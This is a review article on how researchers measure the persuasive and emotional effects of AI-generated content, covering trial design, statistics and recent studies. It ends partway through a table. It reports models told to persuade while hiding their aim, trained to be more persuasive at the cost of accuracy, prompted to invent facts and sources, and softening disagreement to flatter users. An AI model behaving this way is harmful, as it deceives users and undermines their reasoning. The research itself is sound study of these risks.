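# Measuring how strongly AI-generated content changes beliefs and feelings

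## What it means to measure persuasion and emotional impact

AI models write for and talk with hundreds of millions of people, and researchers want to know how much this output changes what people believe, feel and do. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that follow a simple pattern. A person reads a policy proposal, such as allowing more house-building on farmland, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. They then spend a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the proposal, and rate their agreement again. Their rating might rise from 42 to 55, for example.

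*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three very large experiments with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated three statements about one political issue, explained their view in writing, talked with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statements again. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

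### From a change to an effect

The 13-point change between 42 and 55 may not be an effect of the chatbot, because other things could have produced it. The survey made this person think about house-building, perhaps for the first time, and thinking alone can change an opinion. The first mark may have been careless. Marks near the ends of a scale also tend to move back towards the middle on a second try, because chance helped put them there. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can look very much like persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for leniency when a participant's first rating of a wrongdoing was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions. The researchers report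 that further analyses ruled this explanation out, which the before-and-after ratings alone could not have done.

To measure a chat's effect on one person, researchers would need to know how that person would have answered without it, which nobody can observe. They can measure the average effect on a group, though, by randomly assigning some people to talk to the persuasive chatbot and others to do something else, called the control condition. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in age, politics, mood and traits nobody measured. If their average ratings afterwards differ by more than chance would produce, the chat caused the difference, and that difference is the persuasive effect. For example, if the chat group's average rises from 42 to 55 and the control group's rises from 42 to 47, the effect is 8 points, and the other 5 points of the chat group's rise have some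 other cause.

The first rating is still worth collecting because most of the variation in people's second ratings comes from differences that existed before the study, and researchers can subtract much of it. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, and gave most of them a spoken conversation with an AI model. Among those who had no conversation, first and second answers correlated at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When answers are this stable without a conversation, researchers can detect even a small shift.

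The size of a measured effect depends partly on what the comparison group does. Frantzi and colleagues had theirs record their own views aloud, so the effect excludes any change that comes from people talking through their own views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had the comparison group chat with an AI about impressions of autumn, which controls for the experience of chatting with an AI at all. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used printed-style information cards slanted towards one side. An effect of zero in that design would mean that the chatbot did no better than the one-sided cards, but it could still have persuaded people.

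The term "control group" can mislead, because a control group may also receive the persuasive content. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in the control group. Everyone in that experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, and only what they learned about it beforehand was randomly assigned. The 12.6 points are therefore a before-and-after change, while the random assignment supports estimates of how the effect of one kind of notice differs from that of another.

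Random assignment also keeps groups comparable only as long as people stay in the study. If a chatbot annoys people who disagree with it and they quit, those who remain will agree with it more on average, even if it changed no one's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that dropout differed across conditions. Their main results held when they replaced each missing final rating with the person's first rating, which assumes the chat had no effect.

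### Units and uncertainty

Suppose that after an experiment, the group that talked to a persuasive chatbot averages 55 on a 0 to 100 scale and the comparison group averages 47. The effect is 8 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the scale. Researchers use the same unit to compare shares of people. If 38% of one group would vote for a proposal and 30% of the other would, the difference is also 8 pp.

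A standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of individual answers from their average. If the SD is 25 points in this example, the 8-point effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. Dividing by the SD makes results on a five-point scale and a hundred-point scale comparable, but the figure then depends on how much the participants disagree with one another. In a more uniform sample with an SD of 20, the same 8 points would be 0.4 SD.

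The estimated difference also depends on which people happened to land in which group. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the experiment were repeated. With 100 people in each group, it is the square root of (25² ÷ 100 + 25² ÷ 100), or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 1 to about 15. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval shrinks to between 7.3 and 8.7. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

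Velez and colleagues report one result in several of these units. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, by 0.36 SD (95% interval 0.305 to 0.412), or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation moved 21 in every 100 people (interval 16.9 to 24.9). A five-point scale is four points long, so 0.49 points is about 12% of its length, and a journalist could accurately report either "12" or "21". The vote figure is higher because a small change in attitude is enough to switch the vote of anyone already near the line between yes and no.

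An average shift of eight points can mean that everyone shifted by eight points, or that one person in ten shifted by eighty and the rest didn't change. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also count the people who crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model argued for, and those who started on that side and moved further in that direction.

### Five things that are often run together

People who call AI output powerful may mean that it changes beliefs, stirs feelings, holds attention, wins approval or manipulates people, any of which can happen without the others.

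AI-generated content can change a belief, evoke a feeling, hold attention, win approval or be an attempt at manipulation, and each can happen without the others. A chatbot that tells a traveller the last train leaves at 23.10, not 23.40, changes a belief, but the traveller feels little, closes the window at once and forms no view of the chatbot. An AI-generated picture of an open wound evokes a feeling, but most viewers look away with their opinions unchanged. A word game with a chatbot may hold someone's attention for an hour without teaching or moving them, and they may later think it a poor use of time. A thumbs-up for an AI model that tidies up an address list shows only approval. A booking assistant that claims only two rooms are left when there are forty is attempting manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning. The attempt fails if the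 customer has seen the trick before and ignores it.

Some experiments also found that people's views changed without matching differences in how they rated the chatbot or how angry they felt. Teng and colleagues found that participants' moral ratings changed after they talked with a persuasive chatbot, though they liked it no more than a neutral one and found it no more convincing. With 53 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in liking, so the finding is suggestive at best. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both attitudes and anger. Attitudes moved by about 13 points in the two groups that did not learn of the chatbot's persuasive purpose, while average anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale in every group.

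Frantzi and colleagues studied flattery, specifically a model's habit of softening every disagreement until the user's view goes unchallenged. This habit was associated with good feelings, a sense of agreement and a belief that the AI had been persuasive, but not with any change of opinion. As the researchers partly acknowledge, this evidence is limited because they did not assign flattery at random, and it appeared in 87% to 98% of conversations, which left few without it for comparison. Their result on stance is firmer because they randomly assigned which side the model took. The model changed opinions much more when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough than when it argued the opposite, yet participants found the two about equally persuasive. People's own reports of whether a conversation persuaded them therefore appear to be a poor substitute for measuring changes in their opinions.

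### Confounds and demand effects

A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result. For example, companies' largest AI models differ from smaller ones in both size and post-training, so comparing them doesn't show whether size itself makes a model more persuasive. Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this confound by giving a set of openly available models identical post-training. Among those models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with 1.83 percentage points more persuasion (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own, differing post-training, the estimate was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The second estimate doesn't show whether size had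 stopped mattering or differences in post-training had hidden its effect.

Random assignment makes the people in each group alike, but it doesn't remove confounds of this sort because the texts can still differ in several ways. If researchers show one group a moving appeal and another a dry one, and the moving appeal is also longer and better argued, they learn that it worked better but not why.

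Demand effects come from the participants. The psychologist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by working out what the researcher hopes to find and supplying it. In the house-building example, a person who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side can guess why they are being asked the same question again, and might add ten points to their answer out of politeness.

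Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how serious demand effects are by repeating five well-known political science designs with over 12,000 respondents and telling a random share of them what the experiment was about, in some versions including the hypothesis. On average, the treatment effects did not change. Even when the researchers offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, they found differences only in some cases and none when they pooled the experiments. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants in each direction across 11 standard tasks to see how far their answers would shift, and arrived at bounds averaging 0.13 SD. In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the likely impact is limited and that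 good design is normally sufficient.

This is reassuring for large effects and less so for small ones. A distortion of 0.13 SD could account for about a third of the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues found after one conversation, and for all of an effect of 0.1 SD. These tests also didn't involve long conversations with a chatbot, where the purpose is easier to guess than in a short survey item. The closest evidence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who showed one group the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. If participants had mainly been trying to please the researchers, a clearer idea of what was wanted should have increased the shift, but it fell by half, to 6.3 points. That counts against a wish to please as the main explanation, though not decisively. The instructions revealed what the campaign behind the chatbot wanted,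 and people may resist a campaign while still wanting to help a researcher.

### Two meanings of "at scale"

Writers on AI persuasion use "at scale" to mean two things. One is the size of the test. Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants on 707 political issues, and in the *Science* version they add that these were 42,357 separate people, some of whom took part more than once. Samples that large give narrow intervals, so the researchers could show that tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. That difference would be too small to detect in the example above, which had 100 people per group.

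The other meaning is reach. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, and an effect too small to notice in one person could still matter across a population that size. But the total effect depends on how many of those people encounter the persuasive content. A conversation that wins over one voter in a hundred yields 100,000 votes only if ten million people have that conversation. Even a huge experiment can't show how many people would do so on their own, because it pays its participants to take part. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the same experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the real-world impact uncertain because it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

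People were worried about the reach of AI persuasion before most of the measurements were made. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" some time before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he did not specify which humans AI would surpass, or whom it would persuade of what. A cruder demonstration of the risk came in May 2025, when, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could in principle do the same more subtly.

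AI can also persuade people without anyone intending it to. Altman had come to worry more about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). For example, in a study by Frantzi and colleagues, a model shifted opinion by 0.37 points on an 11-point scale even when it had no instruction to take a side.

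AI developers need to know whether any of these measurements could serve as a warning. Some companies have adopted dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they commit to adding safeguards or withholding a model. Google DeepMind has used experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues in its safety reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. A threshold for persuasion would have to specify the comparison group as well as the number, because an 8-point advantage over a chat about autumn is not equivalent to the same advantage over a set of slanted cards.

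## The persuasive effect of a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Other trials of AI persuasion follow much the same steps, so theirs show how such trials usually work.

### The steps of a trial

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person first wrote a few sentences about one thing they would change in the world, and an AI model screened out anyone whose answer was incoherent. This screening happened before random assignment, so it could not make the groups differ, but it did limit the trial to people who were willing to type.

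A computer then gave each participant a randomly chosen political statement, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, how much they thought it was a bad idea and how much they thought it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and averaged the three, which partly evens out careless answers.

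In the first experiment, participants had a 75% chance of being assigned to a persuasive conversation, a 5% chance of being assigned to read a persuasive message of about 200 words, and a 20% chance of being assigned to the control group. Most of the control group talked with an AI model about a non-political topic. In the later experiments, these topics included dogs, office work and printed books.

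The researchers also chose at random which model each participant talked to, which persuasive strategy the model's instructions described, and whether the model received information about the participant. They made these choices separately, so they can answer several questions with one experiment. For example, they can compare two strategies by averaging over all the models, because each model used both strategies about equally often.

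The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant without revealing that aim, and to push people who already agreed to agree more strongly. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. They then answered the same three questions, explained any change in their answers, rated the conversation and read a debrief that disclosed its purpose. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their ratings again.

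### Why the first rating saves participants

To estimate the effect, researchers fit an equation to everyone's answers:

final rating = a + b × treatment + c × first rating + error

Treatment is 1 for someone who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for someone in the control group. The persuasive effect is b, the average difference in final ratings between people in the two groups who gave the same first rating. The coefficient c measures how closely final ratings follow first ratings, and the error is the part of a person's final rating that the equation doesn't explain.

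In the second experiment, c was 0.79. For people who talked to an openly available model that had not been trained in persuasion, the predicted final rating was 19.6 + 0.79 × first rating. Someone who began at 50 would on average finish at about 59, and someone who began at 80 would finish at about 83. These rises of 9 and 3 points are before-and-after changes, not persuasive effects, because both predictions are based only on people who had a persuasive conversation.

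Including the first rating hardly changes the expected value of b, but it makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose that final ratings have an SD of 27 points and correlate at 0.85 with first ratings. First ratings then account for about 72% of the variance (the SD squared) in final ratings, because 0.85² is about 0.72, and only the remaining 28% adds noise to the estimate.

Now suppose researchers want to tell apart two models whose effects differ by 2 points. They usually ask for 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, 80 out of 100 such experiments would detect it. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

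n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

where r is the correlation between the ratings and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Without first ratings, r drops out and n is 2 × 7.84 × 729 ÷ 4, or about 2,860 people per group. With them, the researchers multiply by 1 − 0.7225 and need only about 790. Simply subtracting each person's first rating from their final one would do nearly as well, at about 860 per group. Regression is slightly more efficient because it estimates c from the data, while subtraction forces it to be 1.

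These values are illustrative but realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with about 5,300 people talking to each, and the difference had a standard error of 0.30 points. Calculating the standard error from the example's values gives 0.28.

Because the formula divides by d squared, the number of people needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,200 people per group, and detecting the 0.43 points that tailoring added would take about 17,000.

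### Conversation, written text and the month after

Campaigns can already send millions of written messages, so these are a natural comparison for conversations. In the first experiment, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and its conversation added 3.60. The conversations therefore moved people about 50% more than the messages did. However, a nine-minute conversation takes much more time than reading 200 words and contains far more argument, so the design does not separate the effect of interaction from the effect of length.

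A month later, 36% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversation remained. Participants in the same experiment had a second conversation, on a wider set of issues, and 42% of its effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues call these changes durable, which seems fair for a single short chat.

However, their supplementary tables show that conversation had lost almost all of its advantage after a month. The first conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.17 (95% interval 2.14 to 4.19), while the written message's effect had fallen from 6.05 to 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50). The intervals are wide enough that conversation might still have been a point or more ahead, but its lead had shrunk by more than chance would readily produce. On this evidence, someone planning a campaign a month before a vote would have little reason to prefer the chatbot to the message.

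### Model size and training

To study the effect of model size, the researchers compared 17 models whose training computation varied by a factor of more than 10,000. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), moved opinion by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters moved it by 8.7 points. Across all 17, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

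The fitted line adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in computation, so each further gain of the same size through scale alone requires ten times as much computation. The leading models of early 2025 had a persuasive effect of about 10.6 points. From there, the line predicts a gain of 1.59 points for ten times the computation and 3.19 for a hundred times, assuming it stays straight beyond the models tested. A flexible curve predicted the results of left-out models about as well, so gains from size could also flatten or steepen.

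Post-training can matter more than computation. The GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training because they assume the two versions are the same size. They also describe developers' methods as opaque, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which change made the model more persuasive, or whether the company intended that effect.

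The researchers then trained models to persuade in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained Llama models on about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which people's ratings had moved further than a regression on their first ratings and backgrounds predicted. This increased the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Training on successful conversations apparently does little to make a model more persuasive, perhaps because much of their success depended on the person being persuaded.

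The other way used a reward model, which scores possible outputs. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. On the Llama models, this added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose about 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0. That made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

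The same technique added only 0.63 points on the big companies' models. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the scorer has less variety to choose from. The result for the small Llama raises more concern about misuse, because a company can monitor or restrict a model it hosts but not one that anyone can download.

### Instructions, personal data and facts

Each persuading model received one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies from research on political persuasion. In moral reframing, for example, the persuader ties the issue to the listener's values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks questions and listens at length before arguing.

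| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction, all experiments (pp) | Same, third experiment only (pp) | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free mix of all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| What other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
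| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given the basic instruction (10.60 points against 8.34). Moral reframing and deep canvassing made models less persuasive than using no strategy. The researchers limit this finding to the strategies as these models carried them out, and it may not apply when humans use them. Deep canvassing spends much of a short conversation on listening, and people may not feel listened to by a machine.

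Tailoring the conversation to the participant mattered much less than public debate about "microtargeting" suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model a participant's first rating and written reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations that included such details, and giving the reward model these details along with age, party and other traits. Each method added less than one point. The model without these details could still read and answer whatever the person typed, so the experiment measures what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. A profile might add more to an advertisement, which can't ask questions.

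The researchers attribute the persuasiveness of facts to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Across the eight instructions, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all the experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the companies' own models. Participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot" followed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how an AI model counts claims.

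This is good evidence that information density correlates with persuasion, but weaker evidence that adding claims causes it. The correlation of 0.77 is based on only eight instructions, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The instructions were randomly assigned, but the number of claims was not. The instruction about facts also asked for new information, clear explanation and a logical case, so it may have improved the arguments as well as adding claims. In the table, models that stressed what other people think made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, but persuaded less in the third experiment. A claim about how many neighbours support a policy counts towards information density, but it gives the listener little reason to think the policy is good.

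### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Overall, 81% scored above 50. Accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For xAI's Grok-3, the figures were 45% and 73%. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but 2.22 points less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.89 points without making them more persuasive.

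The scores have some support, since on 198 messages they correlated at 0.84 with the average judgement of two professional fact-checkers. However, the researchers selected messages spread evenly across the whole range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. All the messages also came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models, so the scorer may do worse on the models that made the most errors.

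The data suggest that falsehoods do not make a conversation more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information. Its accuracy fell by 2.51 points and its persuasive effect by 0.73 points, though the drop in persuasion could be due to chance. This test alone is weak evidence because accuracy fell so little. But a comparison across conditions in the third experiment supports the same conclusion. Each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no increase.

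The most likely explanation is that a model runs short of accurate claims when pressed for more facts. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. Otherwise it made about 9, roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate. The additional accurate claims may account for most of the persuasion, but the conversations still left people with more false information.

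Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the most effective model, training, instruction and personal data. They used a statistical model to predict which conditions would persuade most, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. To avoid overstating the effect, they made each prediction with a model fitted to other conversations. The average effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people in the 500 who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

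### Newer models and campaign advertisements

The newest models in those experiments date from early 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people and compared some of these models with real campaign advertisements. Participants considered either a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers mostly report the change in the share of people who agree with the model's side, not points on a 0 to 100 scale.

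In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for the tuition policy, some watched a 43-second video of a human advocate, and a control group mostly watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate's video by 13.5. The gap was proportionally narrower on the full five-point scale, where the chatbots raised support by 0.57 points and the video by 0.42.

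The comparison is less reliable for the minimum wage, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers used a figure from an earlier experiment instead, in which the advertisement had moved 9.7 people in a hundred. After they reweighted that sample to resemble the new one on ten measured traits, the figure was 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the samples.

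The researchers conclude that AI models now outperform standard campaign advertisements. The tuition result supports this conclusion when one conversation is compared with one viewing of a video advertisement. It doesn't show that the models' arguments are better than the video's. A chat could run for more than eight minutes, while the video achieved two-thirds of the chat's effect in under a minute. A video can also reach people who would never open a chatbot.

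Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about tuition fees. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested 12 models in experiments on three real elections and found that the conversations affected which candidate people preferred. They also compared their results with political advertisements, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, they took the advertising figures from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. People also may not vote for the candidate they say they prefer after a conversation.

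### When the same instruction helps one model and hurts another

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which four models argued against whatever view the participant held. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the rest used the instruction about facts and evidence that had worked best for Hackenburg's team.

| Model | Both instructions combined (pp) | Plain instruction (pp) | Facts and evidence (pp) |
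|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over the models, the instruction to use facts made no clear difference. It seems to have made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, while GPT-5's effect fell by almost half. GPT-4.1's effect also fell in the August experiment, though by less, from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the GPT-5 result is unlikely to be due to chance.

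To find out why, the researchers had AI models identify ten persuasive techniques in the conversations and rate how strongly each appeared. The instruction raised GPT-5's rating for named sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8 out of 5, but GPT-5 also asked participants fewer questions about themselves and made fewer suggestions for action, such as signing a petition. Across all the conversations, suggestions for action had the strongest positive association with opinion change, while sources and numbers had essentially none.

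The suggestions may not have caused the change. A chatbot is more likely to propose a petition to someone whose view is already shifting, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating their associations as causal. Their result still casts doubt on the idea that facts are generally what makes a chatbot persuasive. But the earlier experiments covered hundreds of British issues, while Chen and colleagues' covered two American ones on which many people may already have heard the main facts. The studies also used different measures, one counting claims and the other rating cited evidence. Still, the two teams used the same instruction, and the change of models appears to have made a large difference. The instruction's benefit had already varied between models in Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, from about 2 points for the August 2024 GPT-4o to 5 for GPT-4.5.

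### What a ranking of models can show

Chen and colleagues describe their ranking as stable, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. Grok's last place is clear in the November experiment, where Grok 4 had the smallest effect for both issues and both sides of each, whether measured on the five-point scale or by the share of people agreeing. A fair trial can show that one model moves people less than the others under the same conditions.

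It is less certain which model ranks first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led in three of the four combinations of issue and side when the researchers counted people who agreed, but in only two when they used the five-point scale. On that scale, it moved people by an average of 0.58 points and GPT-5 by 0.56. Models ranked next to each other are often this hard to separate. On the minimum wage in August, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.1, each with a standard error of 1.2. The standard error of the difference is up to 1.7 points, about as large as the difference.

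The ranking also depends on the instruction the models are given. GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction and last with the one about facts. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would try several instructions and keep the best, so each model's best result is more informative than its average for judging risk. The best results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are nearly equal, at 20.4 and 20.3, though each is the better of only two attempts.

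A model's rank doesn't show why it was more or less persuasive. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation in the November experiment and Grok 4 wrote 579, so length could explain part of the gap between them. Rank also depends on whether a model is willing to persuade. Almost every model did as instructed, with a single refusal by Claude in the November experiment, but a model that often refused would rank low however persuasive it could be. And because a ranking gives only the order of the models, the top model on a list may be harmless or the bottom one dangerous. Grok 4 came last in August on the tuition question but was still more persuasive than the advertisement.

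Finally, a ranking applies only to the model versions tested. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 in the same experiment. A developer that relied on a test of the older version would therefore have been wrong about the newer one.

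## AI compared with human persuaders

To find out where a human persuader would rank among AI models, researchers have to put people through the same trial as the models, with the same issues, time limit and kind of listener. They also have to decide which people to recruit, and much of the disagreement about "superhuman" persuasion comes from that choice.

### What "superhuman persuasion" could mean

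When people say that AI is more persuasive than humans, they can mean three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an AI model persuades better than the average person, meaning that its average persuasive effect is larger than that of ordinary people under the same conditions. Researchers can test this directly by recruiting a fair sample of ordinary people as persuaders and randomly assigning listeners to them or to the model.

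A stronger claim is that the model persuades better than any person, so its e exceeds the highest human e. A trial can only compare the model with the persuaders who agreed to take part, and a model could beat the average debater but lose to the best one. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from "peak human" persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political conversation. Researchers can hire canvassers but are unlikely to recruit persuaders as skilled as Clinton.

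The most extreme claim is that a model could persuade anyone of anything. A single listener who holds out refutes it for the conditions tested, while no number of successes could prove it. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* argues that intelligence alone would not give an AI this power through a single text or audio channel. A far superhuman chess program with only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and being limited to a few hundred words may be a similar handicap. Believers in stronger forms of AI persuasion reply that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already win over certain listeners to a startling degree, and that an AI with all their methods could pick the one that suits each listener. This is a reasonable case that an AI could outdo any single human, but it doesn't show that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, because some listeners may resist every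 method.

### Written arguments by amateurs and consultants

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* reported one of the early comparisons. Researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, and wrote a claim for each side. For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument for it.

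The human arguments raised support the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus's arguments was small and not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that the model was roughly as persuasive as humans, but acknowledged that the human writers were not experts in persuasion. The comparison probably understates what the model could do, because the researchers averaged its results over four prompts. The prompt that worked best across the models allowed them to invent facts and sources.

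The size of the effects is less certain than the comparison between humans and AI. To check for changes unrelated to the arguments, the researchers showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and ratings barely changed. But ratings may well drift more on topics people have never thought about. This drift would raise the human and AI scores alike, so it is unlikely to have produced the near-tie.

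*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants rather than amateurs. The consultants wrote 18 short messages for and against statements about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, and GPT-4 was given the same task. Of the 4,955 participants, a control group read no messages and the rest read one on each issue. GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' when they supported a statement and 2.4 points further when they opposed it.

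Nearly all of that lead came from messages associated with the American right, where GPT-4 was ahead by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On the left-leaning messages, no difference was distinguishable from zero. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. They don't seem to have put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as their left-leaning ones. Consultants also tend to work in groups, over weeks, on slogans and speeches, so this task was somewhat different from their usual work.

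In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) summarises a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of seven comparisons from 2023 to 2025. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders in live chat, and paid the humans for success. Other papers cite this work as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly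 assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer the persuader argued for, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Same, when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
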